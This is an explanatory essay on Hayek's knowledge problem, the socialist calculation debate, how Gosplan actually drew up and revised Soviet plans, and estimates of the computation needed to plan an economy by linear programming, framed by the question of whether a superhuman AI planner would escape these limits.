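# Hayek's Knowledge Problem, Soviet Central Planning and the Limits of Superhuman AI Planners

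## What did Hayek say a planner could not know?

The knowledge problem is an argument in economics about why central planning works badly. Under central planning, one authority decides what every farm, mine and factory in a country makes, which materials each uses and where the output goes. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) argued that no such authority could have the facts needed to make these decisions well, because those facts are spread among millions of people, each of whom knows only a few of them. He developed the argument between 1935 and 1945 as part of the socialist calculation debate, which was about whether a socialist state could plan production rationally at all. The debate began in Vienna just after the First World War, and economists were still publishing on it a century later.

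If planners failed because they could not do the calculations, more computing power would help, and an AI with enough of it might plan very well, but it may change little if they failed because they lacked the facts to calculate with. The computation problem is the difficulty of working out the best plan once all the facts about resources, methods and aims are known. The knowledge problem is that no single mind ever has all these facts, because different people hold them, cannot always put them into words, see them go out of date, or have yet to discover them. The incentive problem is that the people who hold the facts or carry out the plan gain by misreporting, or by meeting the letter of a target. A superhuman planner, meaning an AI that reasons and computes far better than any person or organisation but does not start out knowing every fact, would do many of the calculations easily, but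 it is much less clear whether it would escape the knowledge and incentive problems.

### Mises and the goods that nobody sells

Austria's Social Democrats entered government in 1918, and the social scientist Otto Neurath wanted to carry the methods of the war economy into peacetime. Administrators would plan "in kind", using physical quantities instead of money. Ludwig von Mises, an economist at the Austrian Chamber of Commerce, answered him in a 1920 essay. The essay appeared in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, Mises and colleagues, 1935), which Hayek edited.

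Mises conceded that citizens of a socialist state could still swap their rations, and that the swaps would produce real prices for consumer goods. If people trade one cigar for five cigarettes, an office that hands out three cigarettes in place of a cigar gives the recipient too little. The problem is with land, ore, machines and half-finished goods, which have no prices because the state owns them all and nobody buys or sells them. Hoff (1949), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society*, noted that this holds by definition, since a community that owns the means of production in common has no market for them.

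Hayek's introduction to the 1935 collection illustrates why planners need a standard of value even if they can count their resources. Two engineers each propose a way to grow all the food a country needs. One proposal leaves plenty of land but little labour for everything else, and the other leaves plenty of labour but little land. Without a standard of value, the engineers cannot tell which is cheaper, because acres and hours cannot be added together. They could settle the question by themselves only if land were the only scarce thing. Mises's example was a choice between damming a river for electricity, extending a coal mine and making better use of coal already dug. He also rejected hours of labour as the common unit, because an hour of skilled work differs from an hour of the simplest work, and two articles that take the same labour may use up very different amounts of raw material.

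So far the argument is about a missing unit of account and doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt 2024), a history from the Austrian side, points out that Mises granted the planners complete information about the technology of their day and still expected them to fail. He also wrote that the mind of one man, "be it never so cunning", is too weak to grasp the importance of any one of the countless goods that go into production, and that private ownership creates a kind of intellectual division of labour. The remark about division of labour points towards Hayek, but the one about weak minds concerns human minds and might not apply to a larger one.

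### The planner's equations

An answer to Mises existed before he wrote. In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a socialist "ministry of production" by means of a system of equations, of the same sort that economists use for a competitive market. A stripped-down system of this kind fits in three lines. Suppose a country makes n products out of m scarce resources. Write xⱼ for the output of product j and pⱼ for its price, rᵢ for the amount of resource i that the country has and wᵢ for the value of one unit of it, and aᵢⱼ for the amount of resource i that goes into one unit of product j. A consistent plan then has to satisfy:

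- xⱼ = Dⱼ(p, w) for every product, where Dⱼ is the amount people would buy at those prices and the incomes that go with them;
- aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ = rᵢ for every resource, so that the plan uses what there is and no more;
- pⱼ = a₁ⱼw₁ + a₂ⱼw₂ + … + aₘⱼwₘ for every product, so that its price equals its cost.

Once one good serves as the unit of value, there are as many independent equations as unknowns. The unknowns include the w's, the values of land, ore and machines that Mises said no socialist office could have. Solving the equations gives these values without a market for them.

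Hayek believed that the American economist Fred Taylor and the British economist H. D. Dickinson were arguing along these lines around 1930. In his closing essay for the collection by Pierson and colleagues, he conceded that the idea was not contradictory. His objection concerned the r's, the a's and the D's, which are assumed to be known in the algebra.

The r's are the list of what the country has. A machine's usefulness depends on its wear and location, so the planner has to treat each machine individually. The same batch of goods counts as a different good if it is in another town, packed differently or a year older. Hayek concluded that the list would need almost as many types of equipment as there are single pieces of it. The a's stand for technical knowledge, all of which would have to be gathered by the few people who write the equations. Hayek called that absurd even for knowledge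 that people already have. He added that much of what engineers use is not ready-made knowledge but "a technique of thought" with which they find new solutions when circumstances change. The D's would be complete lists of what consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices, and nobody has ever seen most of those combinations.

The Marxist economist Maurice Dobb had proposed eliminating the D's by dropping consumers' free choice. Hayek replied that this would help the planner very little. A dictator who ranks all the aims himself still has to deal with bad weather, broken machines, sick workers and mines that run out, and to compare costs with results. I think this is one of the more important passages in the essay for anyone thinking about planners other than socialist ministries, because it applies to a planner with any aims.

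### A board that adjusts prices

By 1935, economists were discussing a way to plan without solving equations. Planners could start from the old capitalist prices and correct them by trial and error. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, and Abba Lerner, who was working in Britain, turned this into a full scheme in a series of papers between 1934 and 1937. In the scheme, as Boettke and colleagues describe it, the state owns the factories, but consumers spend their wages as they like and workers choose their jobs. A central board announces prices for machines and materials, and managers treat those prices as fixed. Managers must minimize their costs and charge marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The board watches its warehouses, lowering prices where stocks pile up and raising them where stocks run down.

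This is a better answer to Hayek than his admirers tend to admit. The board only has to watch stock levels. It no longer needs the a's, because each manager keeps track of his own, or the D's, because shoppers reveal as much of them as it needs. The American economist Robert Heilbroner recalled in 1990 that 50 years earlier people thought Lange had decisively won the argument. By 1990 Heilbroner had changed his mind and thought Mises was right.

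Hayek had made two objections before Lange published. First, socialism would change what people earn and buy so much that the old prices would be a poor starting point. Second, almost any change in one price requires changes in hundreds of others, by differing amounts, and a board issuing orders one after another could never keep up. He later replied with a more fundamental objection, that a rule such as "charge marginal cost" describes where competition ends up but doesn't help a manager get there, because someone first has to find the lowest cost, which changes from day to day. The rule also doesn't explain why a manager on a salary should bother to look. Lange thought that question lay outside economics, and the lecture notes of Evan Durbin, a British socialist economist, open with the words "No truck with incentive talk".

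Hayek's reply drew on "Economics and Knowledge", an address he gave in November 1936, published in 1937 and reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948). Economists often start from "data", Latin for "things given", and Hayek asked to whom they are given. An economist knows every fact about the economy in his model, but people in a real economy know different facts, and some of their beliefs are false. For example, brickmakers, plumbers and families saving for a deposit all make plans that fit together only if they add up to the same number of houses, and nobody ensures that they do. Hayek called this spread of knowledge among people the division of knowledge, by analogy with the division of labour, and thought it the central problem of economics as a social science.

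Hayek admitted that he had solved little and that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when and how people's plans come to agree. This also weakens his own case for markets, because showing that a planner lacks the facts doesn't explain how a market supplies them.

### "The Use of Knowledge in Society"

Hayek made his fullest attempt at the second task nine years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that if somebody had all the relevant information, a settled list of preferences and full knowledge of the available means, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". Society's problem, he said, is how to use facts that nobody has in their totality, which is emphatically not the same as this computation problem. Society can try to bring those facts to one authority, or it can give each person the additional information they need to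 fit their plans to everyone else's.

Which of these works better depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules. He contrasted this with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, someone may know of a machine that stands idle half the week, or of surplus stock that could keep a factory running during a supply interruption. A shipper makes his living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent knows which houses are about to come onto the market. These people are all useful even though they know no science that the planner lacks.

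Hayek thought the planner could not collect this knowledge in statistics. To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. A ministry can know that the country has 9,000 pumps without knowing that the one in the next village fits the pipe. Hayek therefore concluded that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

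That man, however, knows his own yard but little of what happens beyond it, and almost anything beyond it might affect what he should do. Hayek's answer is that he needs to know how much harder or easier his materials have become to get, compared with other things he could use. He can read this from their prices, without knowing which events caused the change.

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails, and the price goes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that it rises from £10 to £14 a kilo. A maker of food cans can replace a kilo of tin with lacquer and extra steel for £12, which is now worth doing, so he uses less tin. A maker of solder would have to spend £40 to replace the same kilo, so he keeps buying. The saving is therefore made in cans, where tin is easier to replace, although nobody has compared cans with solder. The can-maker's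 orders for lacquer then push up its price, other users of lacquer begin to economise, and the effect spreads from tin's substitutes to the substitutes for those.

The can-maker learns from the price that somebody else will now pay £14 for his kilo of tin. He does not learn which mine closed, which industry has started buying, where it is or how long the change will last. Hayek thought it significant that the can-maker does not need to know these things. That is right for making this week's cans, but less so for deciding whether to build a new plant for cans without tin. A short strike and a permanently exhausted mine may produce the same price today, but only the exhausted mine justifies the plant. Traders who deal in tin for later delivery can help, but they do so by finding out about the strike. Hayek's own account relies on a few people who know of the change directly and act on it.

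The same figures show how the three problems differ. A planner who has both the £12 and the £40 can see at once that the can-maker should give up tin. With a hundred thousand interdependent goods the task becomes hard, but if he has all the figures it is still a computation problem. If he lacks them, he has a knowledge problem. The £12 is a fact about one workshop, and perhaps nobody had worked it out before the price gave somebody a reason to. If the planner asks for the figure, the can-maker has a reason to answer £40 so that he can keep his tin, and the planner has an incentive problem. In the market the can-maker gains nothing by pretending, since he saves £2 on every kilo he gives up. In 1945 Hayek gave incentives barely a sentence, saying that a solution must also provide inducements for people to do the desirable thing without orders.

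Hayek made one concession that later planners would use. He wrote that even a single mind with all the data would not re-examine the whole economy for every small adjustment, but would attach a number to each scarce resource and work with those numbers. Economists now call such a number a shadow price. It measures how much the plan's total value would rise if one more unit of the resource were available. A planner could therefore calculate prices without a market, but would still need to get the facts behind them from somewhere.

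### Dispersed, tacit, changing, undiscovered

People who cite Hayek often use "local" or "tacit" knowledge to mean everything a planner might lack. This conflates at least four properties, and what helps with one may not help with another.

Knowledge is dispersed when different people hold different pieces of it. For example, a storekeeper knows that there are forty spare valves on her shelf. She could write this down in one line, and the planner lacks the fact only because nobody has sent it. Dispersion is the central idea of Hayek's 1945 essay, and it is also the property of knowledge that better communications do most to overcome.

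Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. A furnace hand can tell from the colour of the melt that the steel is ready, but he cannot explain to an apprentice how he does it. Hayek did not use the word "tacit" in his essay, but he came close to the idea when he remarked how much people have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training, and how often they follow rules whose meaning they do not understand. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who made it famous with *Personal Knowledge* in 1958. Later Austrian writers applied it retrospectively to the debate. Boettke and colleagues, for example, describe the knowledge in prices as "often tacit". Hayek did not address how much tacit knowledge engineers can codify, or put into a form that people can store, copy and send.

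Hayek wrote about change throughout the 1945 text and even claimed that economic problems arise only because of it. If a lorry breaks down at ten and a neighbour's lorry is free until noon, a complete and honest report that reaches the ministry at six that evening is useless. Faster reporting would solve this problem, but a fact can also be dispersed without being urgent, as the storekeeper's valves show.

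Some facts are not yet known to anyone. No survey of existing knowledge, however fast or thorough, can settle whether enough people will pay for a night bus to cover its cost, because the passengers themselves don't know until a bus is running. Hayek had such facts in mind in 1935, when he denied that all useful technical knowledge is already "in existence". He gave them less attention in 1945, when he asked which system makes fuller use of existing knowledge, but returned to them in his later work on competition as a way of discovering things. Boettke and colleagues treat them as central. On their reading, the knowledge that guides a market comes into being through buying and selling, so a planner who abolishes the market cannot collect that knowledge.

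### How much of this was about arithmetic?

Based on that reading, Boettke and colleagues say Hayek's point "is not a computational one". This is a fair description of his 1945 essay but a poor one of what he wrote in 1935. In the collection by Pierson and colleagues, Hayek also counted the equations a planner would have to solve. He estimated that an advanced society would have at least hundreds of thousands of commodities, and that every decision would depend on solving as many simultaneous differential equations. Nobody could finish this in a lifetime "with any of the means known at present", and the planners would have to repeat it continuously. So when Lange claimed in 1967 that electronic computers had removed the difficulty, he was answering an argument Hayek had made.

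Even in 1935, Hayek thought a planner's first problem was collecting the facts, a task he called beyond human capacity. Solving the equations was a further step, to consider once somebody had "actually overcome" the first. A faster machine can solve the equations, but it doesn't make the facts easier to collect.

It is harder to tell from Hayek's work how a faster machine would affect the collection of data. In 1945 he wrote that the data "can never be so given" to a single mind, but his reasons do not fully support the word "never". He said that statistics blur the differences between one pump and another and that reports arrive late, but these problems came as much from the forms and telegrams of his day as from the nature of knowledge. Ruling out a planner with a sensor on every pump would take a different argument. The later Austrians argue that no sensor can record what nobody has yet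 discovered. This applies only to undiscovered knowledge, and neither they nor Hayek measured how much of an economy's useful knowledge is undiscovered.

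## How did Gosplan make a plan and carry it out?

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the Soviet Union's economic plans from the 1920s until the government dissolved it in April 1991. For decades Western economists had to work out its methods from published decrees and the industrial press. When the archives opened in the early 1990s, historians could read the planners' drafts, letters and complaints. But the Russian state has restricted access to files from the 1960s onwards more tightly than to those from Stalin's time, so most of the detailed evidence concerns the 1930s and 1940s, when planners did their sums by hand.

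### Who decided what

The Politburo, the Communist Party's inner committee of about ten men, was at the top of the planning system, and Stalin dominated it from about 1932. According to *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of the archival research, the Politburo consistently set three targets in the 1930s: the investment budget in roubles, the grain the state would collect from farms, and the use of foreign currency. It said little about particular industrial goods. In *Soviet Planning Archives* (2003), Markevich and Gregory report that the most detailed Politburo instruction they found for a quarterly plan is in a September 1936 letter to Stalin from his deputy, Lazar Kaganovich. Kaganovich lists total industrial output (19.7 billion roubles, up 17.3 per cent on the previous quarter), the number of railway wagons to load each day (91,000), total investment,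 and the grain, sugar and vodka to put on sale, but gives no figure for steel.

Gosplan turned such totals into a plan, which the government usually approved with a few changes. Gosplan had 50 specialists in 1925 and between 700 and 900 in the 1930s, depending on the count. They worked from the ministries' reports, which used broad categories, and could not even add these up consistently until Gosplan adopted uniform indicators in 1934, as Temin points out in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning*. Its officials also had little wish to know more. Stalin had purged Gosplan's advocates of realistic targets in 1929, and afterwards its officials avoided responsibility where they could. They declined to specify orders by product type or by customer, protesting that "Gosplan is not a supply organization". Gregory and Harrison think Stalin kept the agency mainly because it had no output of its own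 to answer for, and so could tell him the truth about everyone else's.

The ministries ran the factories. Each ministry consisted of main administrations, or *glavki*, one for each branch of industry. The metals administration, for example, was in charge of nearly all metal production in the early 1930s. A ministry employed between 1,000 and 8,000 specialists, so it had many more people than Gosplan who understood furnaces or looms. People at the factories knew things the ministry did not, such as which furnace needed repair and how much ore was in the yard.

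Officials also had to decide which supplier's steel each factory would get. In the 1930s, supply departments inside the ministries did most of this work. Gossnab, the state supply committee, did much of it from 1948 to 1953 and again from 1965 to 1991, allocating materials and equipment that Gosplan did not handle itself. In *The Dictator's Orders*, Gregory likewise separates planning by Gosplan and the finance ministry from the operational allocation of resources.

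### From control figures to requests

Markevich and Gregory reconstructed the calendar of an annual plan from 1930s files. In June or July of the year before, the centre issued a few "control figures", provisional targets for the whole economy. Between August and October, Gosplan extended them to the ministries and republics. Each ministry divided its targets among its glavki, and during the autumn the glavki and factories sent back estimates of what they could make and what they would need. The heavy industry ministry's schedule for the 1939 plan had 19 phases. There was no standing procedure, so the government issued new instructions each year, and officials bargained over the deadlines as well as the numbers.

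A factory's request for materials was supposed to be calculated from its target and a norm, the amount of an input that goes into one unit of output. Norms are the a's in the planner's equations, and in the 1930s supply officials mostly worked without reliable ones. The head of supply in heavy industry said he might give one glavk 100 units and another 90, then reverse this the next quarter and see what happened. "We do this on the basis of feel; there is no explanation", he said. Another official found from reports that factories had met 102 per cent of their production plan with 40 per cent of the supplies they had requested.

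In practice, planners based much of the plan on the previous year's allocation rather than on norms. When Soviet factories began producing motor vehicles in quantity in the early 1930s, the ministry that made them asked to keep almost the entire year's production. The ministry, Gosplan and a Politburo commission each drew up a distribution plan, and at first the plans differed sharply. By the third quarter of 1933, the correlations between them were above 95 per cent. Gregory and Harrison attribute this to everyone's expectation that the next allocation would start from the last one. Starting from the last allocation avoided a great deal of argument, but nothing in the process corrected a bad first allocation.

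### A balance for steel and coal

In November and December, Gosplan and the finance ministry bargained with the ministries over inputs and outputs. Gosplan used material balances to check whether the country could meet all the demands at once. A material balance is a table that compares one good's planned sources (output, imports and stocks) with its planned uses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that making a tonne of steel takes 2 tonnes of coal, and that mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel for rails, props and machinery. Leaving out imports and stocks, a plan for 10 million tonnes of steel and 40 million tonnes of coal balances as follows, in millions of tonnes:

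| | Steel | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 40 |
| Used by steelworks | – | 20 |
| Used by coal mines | 4 | – |
| Left for everyone else | 6 | 20 |

Now the Politburo asks for another million tonnes of steel to build tractors. Gosplan raises the steel target to 11 million tonnes, for which the steelworks need 22 million tonnes of coal instead of 20 million. To avoid taking coal from anyone else, Gosplan has to raise the coal target to 42 million. The mines then need 4.2 million tonnes of steel instead of 4 million, which leaves the plan 200,000 tonnes of steel short. Making that steel takes another 400,000 tonnes of coal, and mining that coal takes another 40,000 tonnes of steel.

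| Round | Steel target | Coal target | Steel still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 42 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 42.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 11.24 | 42.48 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 11.248 | 42.496 | 0.0016 |
| Settled | 11.25 | 42.5 | 0 |

The extra million tonnes for tractors therefore takes 1.25 million tonnes of extra steel and 2.5 million tonnes of extra coal. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous gap, because 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the total extra steel is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 million tonnes. Four rounds reduce the gap to 1,600 tonnes, which is close enough for any real plan. The gap closes more slowly when goods depend more heavily on each other. If the mines needed 0.4 tonnes of steel for each tonne of coal, each round would leave four fifths of the gap, and the plan would still be about 400,000 tonnes short after four rounds.

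With two goods, a clerk can finish this in a few minutes. But steelworks also need ore, electricity and firebricks, each with its own suppliers, and every change to one target requires changes in many other tables. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a data scientist's essay that draws on a 1973 book about Soviet planning, says planners usually took a shortcut by adjusting the targets of the direct suppliers without adjusting those of the suppliers' own suppliers.

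In the example, this means stopping when the coal target reaches 42 million tonnes, with 200,000 tonnes of steel still missing. That shortfall is less than 2 per cent of steel output, but it can cancel the whole increase in steel production. If the tractor factories and other outside users still get all the steel in their plan, the mines get 4 million tonnes of steel instead of 4.2 million and can dig only 40 million tonnes of coal. If the other coal users also get their full 20 million tonnes, the steelworks have enough coal left to make only 10 million tonnes of steel, the same as before the increase.

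A planner can also close the gap without going round the loop. He can lower the norm for coal per tonne of steel, so that the steelworks have to make 11 million tonnes of steel with the old 20 million tonnes of coal. The table will then balance whether or not the furnaces can run on that little coal. Or he can cut everyone else's coal from 20 million tonnes to 18 million, which gives the steelworks the coal they need but leaves others with less for heating in winter.

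Even a full set of consistent balances shows only that a plan is possible. There may be a better plan that uses the same steel and coal, but finding it takes linear programming, a technique Gosplan did not have in the 1930s.

### What aggregation hid

The number of balances was tiny compared with the number of things the country made. In the early 1930s, Gosplan's most comprehensive central balances covered 30 raw materials, 8 energy sources and 4 types of machinery. In later decades, planners often worked with a list of the 10,000 most important commodities, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR*. In 1983, the British economist Alec Nove put the whole range of goods at 12 million identifiably different products, down to particular types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoes, made in close to 50,000 industrial establishments, not counting farms, builders and shops. Shalizi (2012)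 quotes this count in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, but cautions that it still hides differences in quality and that he could not tell from Nove's sources whether it includes services.

The balances left out many goods entirely. Even if 10,000 balances had covered all 12 million products, each would have combined 1,200 on average. Ministries, glavki and supply agencies had to divide the broad categories into specific products, and buyers and sellers settled many of the details in contracts. This was a huge job even within one industry. By the late 1960s, some 60,000 customers were requesting 10,000 types of steel product from about 500 producers, as many types as there were commodities on the entire central list.

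Goods without a balance could run short without any planner seeing it coming. A factory on the central list could have a plan that looked sound in Moscow and still stand idle for months, waiting for a part that was not on the list. Grouping different goods in one balance also caused shortages. Planners recorded steel tubes by the tonne in a few broad classes, and the tonnes made matched the tonnes needed. But thick tubes are easier to make and weigh more, so the tube works made too many of them, and the country was always short of thin ones. This is close to Hayek's complaint that statistics lump together things whose differences matter to the user. Soviet planners made the problem worse by also paying people according to the statistics.

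Most factories made too many different things for a physical target to cover, so their binding targets were set in roubles of output. Gregory and Harrison report that managers at an aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor-quality work in 1934 and rewarded a few days later for fulfilling the plan in roubles. The rouble value of output depended on official prices, and the pricing department of the vast metals administration had three employees. The Politburo also allocated investment, its main instrument, in roubles, and nobody seems to have known how much building and machinery resulted.

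### Orders that came late and then changed

The government approved each year's national plan in late December or early January, but factories waited much longer for their own targets. Metal works were still waiting for their "final" targets in February and March, partly because the supply departments had to find out how much of each special steel customers wanted. In 1937 the metals administration approved most of its factories' annual plans in August and September. Some large textile mills near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they had not seen an annual plan for years.

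Factories kept working when the annual plan was late. Most of their working instructions came from quarterly plans, which went through the same steps as the annual plan in a few weeks but could also be late. The steelworks at Kuznetsk in Siberia did not learn how many metal spikes to make in the second quarter of 1937 until three weeks into the quarter. In the meantime, factories and the metals administration negotiated provisional agreements on the volume and mix of the year's output, and some factories would not sign supply contracts without one. Markevich and Gregory note that governments and public universities elsewhere also begin the year without an approved budget, so lateness alone does not prove that the Soviet economy was unplanned.

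Managers worried more about changes to their plans. In 1946 the aviation minister complained to his colleagues that it was "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Almost any superior could alter a target at any time, because nearly every plan in the files is labelled "draft" or "preliminary". Researchers found only one final annual plan in the ministries' archives, for light industry in 1939, and officials were still changing its targets that December. Early in 1933 the Politburo rejected a vehicle distribution plan that its own transport committee had approved. It tripled the share of the party committee in Kazakhstan and gave 90 per cent of the vehicles to the bodies that controlled the farms. Lower down, the metals administration raised one factory's quarterly target by 30 per cent halfway through the quarter.

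The plan also changed in response to petitions from below for lower targets or more supplies. In 1935, officials from the Gorky region asked to cut their timber target from 25 million to 23 million cubic metres, saying they were short of horses and that floating logs downriver was difficult. The chairman of Gosplan, the timber minister and the fuel commissioner met them in Moscow, kept the target and ordered the ministry to give the region 50 more tractors. Thousands of petitions arrived with each plan, and senior officials could examine only a few this carefully.

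### Did the plan steer the economy?

In his 1980 book *Stalinist Planning for Economic Growth*, the economist Eugène Zaleski used published sources to compare Soviet targets with results from 1928 to 1952. He concluded that this was not really a planned economy. Officials allocated resources case by case after adopting the plan, a practice he called "resource management". Markevich and Gregory's archival findings largely support him. They also show why a factory's own record of fulfilment is poor evidence of whether plans guided the economy. If the ministry changes a target in the last weeks of a quarter, or the factory writes most of its plan afterwards for the files, as many did, reported fulfilment may be near 100 per cent whatever the original plan was. Zaleski's comparison is a much better test because it starts from the targets set beforehand.

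Some of the constant changes only moved tasks from one factory to another and left the metals administration's total the same. In July 1937, for example, the administration asked to change the pig iron targets of three factories without changing the overall figure. But ministry totals changed too, so this explains only some of the revisions. Plans that the government itself had approved were firmer than the rest, and glavki turned petitioners away on those grounds.

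At the end of 1932 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, cancelled the 1933 central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told buyers and sellers to arrange it among themselves. According to the historian R. W. Davies, whose account Gregory and Harrison follow, the result was panic. Buyers placed hugely inflated orders, and sellers, who could be prosecuted for refusing an order, had no instructions on whom to serve first. Prices were not free to ration the equipment, so someone had to allocate it. The supply plans had clearly done that, but it is less clear that they had done it well.

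The plan and its corrections probably steered different things. The Politburo's investment budget and its priority for heavy industry pushed the economy in a definite direction, and real investment roughly quadrupled between 1928 and 1937 while national output doubled. Which factory got which steel in a given month depended much more on the corrections. Stalin readily acknowledged the need for them, writing that no five-year plan could take account of possibilities that people discover only "in the process of work", and that drawing up a plan was only the beginning. Hayek would have agreed that a plan could not anticipate such discoveries, but he would have let people on the spot act on them, whereas Stalin wanted their superiors to change the orders.

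Such a system could still work tolerably if the superiors knew where materials were most needed. Raymond Powell, an American economist, argued in 1977 that officials could allocate resources with some economic sense by using signals other than prices. Markevich and Gregory doubt it. Officials had very little time, and the most insistent demands came from the people best placed to press them. Ordzhonikidze bullied so relentlessly for resources that Stalin wondered whether Gosplan could resist him. Valery Lazarev and Gregory studied requests for vehicles from the Politburo's reserve in 1932 and 1933. They found that political factors, such as a powerful patron's support, helped predict which requests succeeded, while the economic case for a request did not. However, the reserve was separate from the ordinary distribution of vehicles, so these decisions may have been more political than most.

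Even well-informed corrections would have required recalculating other targets, as with steel and coal. A rise in the price of tin gives everybody who buys tin a reason to adjust, but a Soviet official who granted a petition changed only one target, and the other balances stayed right only if somebody then worked through the repeated rounds of recalculation. With several layers of superiors changing targets every week, nobody could have kept up. In July 1937 the director of the Makeevka steelworks protested that the metals administration kept changing his mix of rolled steel in ways "not at all associated with the metals balance", and asked it to stop changing his rail targets.

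## How much computing does it take to plan an economy?

Gosplan's balances could show, at best, that a plan was possible. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician working on a production problem for the plywood industry, found a way to find the best of the possible plans. His technique, linear programming, is the basis for most later hopes of planning an economy by computer.

### Kantorovich's problem

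The notation of Barone's equations will do here too. A country has n products and m scarce resources, and the planner chooses the outputs x₁ to xₙ so as to:

- maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ,
- while keeping aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ rᵢ for every resource i,
- and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every product j.

As before, the a's are the input requirements and the r's are the available resources. The new symbol, vⱼ, is the value the planner puts on one unit of product j. These values replace the consumers' demands in Barone's system. The plan may leave some of a resource unused but can't use more than there is. "Linear" means that the ten-thousandth tractor takes as much steel as the first and adds as much value to the plan.

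Suppose, with invented figures, that a region makes only tractors and lorries, out of steel and labour:

| | One tractor | One lorry | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 4 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Labour (worker-weeks) | 2 | 3 | 900 |
| Value | 10 | 7 | |

If the plan uses all the steel, then 4x₁ + 2x₂ = 1,000, and if it uses all the labour, 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 900. Doubling the labour equation and subtracting the steel equation gives 4x₂ = 800, so the plan is 200 lorries and 150 tractors, worth 7 × 200 + 10 × 150 = 2,900. A linear program that has a best plan always has one at a corner, where enough of the limits meet to fix every output. The other corners are worse, since 250 tractors alone are worth 2,500 and 300 lorries alone 2,100.

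The shadow prices come from the same table. In the best plan, each product that the region makes is worth exactly as much as the resources used to make it. If w₁ is the shadow price of steel and w₂ that of labour, then 4w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 and 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 7, which gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. An extra tonne of steel therefore adds 2 to the total. With 1,001 tonnes, the best plan is 150.375 tractors and 199.75 lorries, worth 2,902.

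Suppose an engineer proposes a lorry that takes 1 tonne of steel and 4 worker-weeks. It uses less steel but more labour than the old one. Hayek's two engineers could not make this kind of choice because they could not add acres to hours. At the shadow prices, the new lorry's inputs are worth 6 and the old one's are worth 7, so the new method is worth adopting, and solving the program again raises the total value to just over 3,000. The comparison did not require anyone to buy or sell steel, so Kantorovich had supplied the unit of account that Mises thought a socialist office could not have, provided that somebody can fill in the table.

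### A thousand years for one plan

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange wanted a board to find prices by trial and error. In 1967, he argued that a computer could take over that work from the market. He also claimed that planning with computers could perform "a function which the market never was able to perform" (quoted in Megger, 2025, *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*). Lange's argument needs an estimate of how long the computer would take.

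The best-known estimate is in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. It relies on the guarantee for interior-point methods, which approach the best plan through the middle of the set of possible plans instead of moving from corner to corner. The number of arithmetic steps is at most proportional to (m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints, and ε is how far from the best plan the answer may be. If m and n both grow a thousandfold, this maximum grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

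In 2012, an ordinary desktop computer with good commercial software could solve a linear program with about 12 million variables in a few minutes. Nove counted about the same number of products in the Soviet economy. But the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand places, 12 million variables become 12 billion, and the program takes about 30 billion times as long to solve. Even if the smaller program took only one second, as Shalizi generously assumed, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

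He also considered ways to reduce the computation. Planners could calculate only the prices and leave the quantities to managers, but no known method finds the prices with less computation than the full plan requires. They could accept a less accurate plan, but computing time depends on ε only through its logarithm, so this saves little. They could split the economy into separate problems, but every industry uses labour, and ignoring such links would bring back some of the mismatches they wanted to eliminate.

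The only much faster procedure he found was a market. The computational economist Robert Axtell had shown that traders who swap goods in pairs come within ε of a set of equilibrium prices in time proportional to n² log(1/ε). An economy a thousand times larger then takes a million times as long, instead of 30 billion times. But the result depends on who happens to meet whom, so the traders may settle on an outcome that nobody would have chosen as the best.

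### Adding up a plan is easier than choosing one

Some of Shalizi's readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown central planning to be tractable. Cockshott published a fast method in 1990, and he and the economist Allin Cottrell built a case for computerised socialism on similar calculations in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). The method starts from the final goods the planners want and works out everything else the economy has to make to produce them. It works in rounds, as with the steel and coal in Gosplan's balances, and each round shrinks the remaining error.

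The calculation is fast because most products use only a few others directly. If n products have k direct inputs each on average, cutting the error to a fraction ε of its starting size takes a number of steps proportional to kn log(1/ε). For fixed k and ε, this grows in line with the number of products. With 12 billion products and 20 inputs each, one round takes 240 billion multiplications. If each round halves the error, 20 rounds cut it to about a millionth of its starting size.

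In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) ran calculations of this type on invented data. A desktop machine solved the equations for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds, even when each good needed up to 2,000 others. That is fast enough for the nightly recalculation he proposed, which would use fresh reports from factories and citizens.

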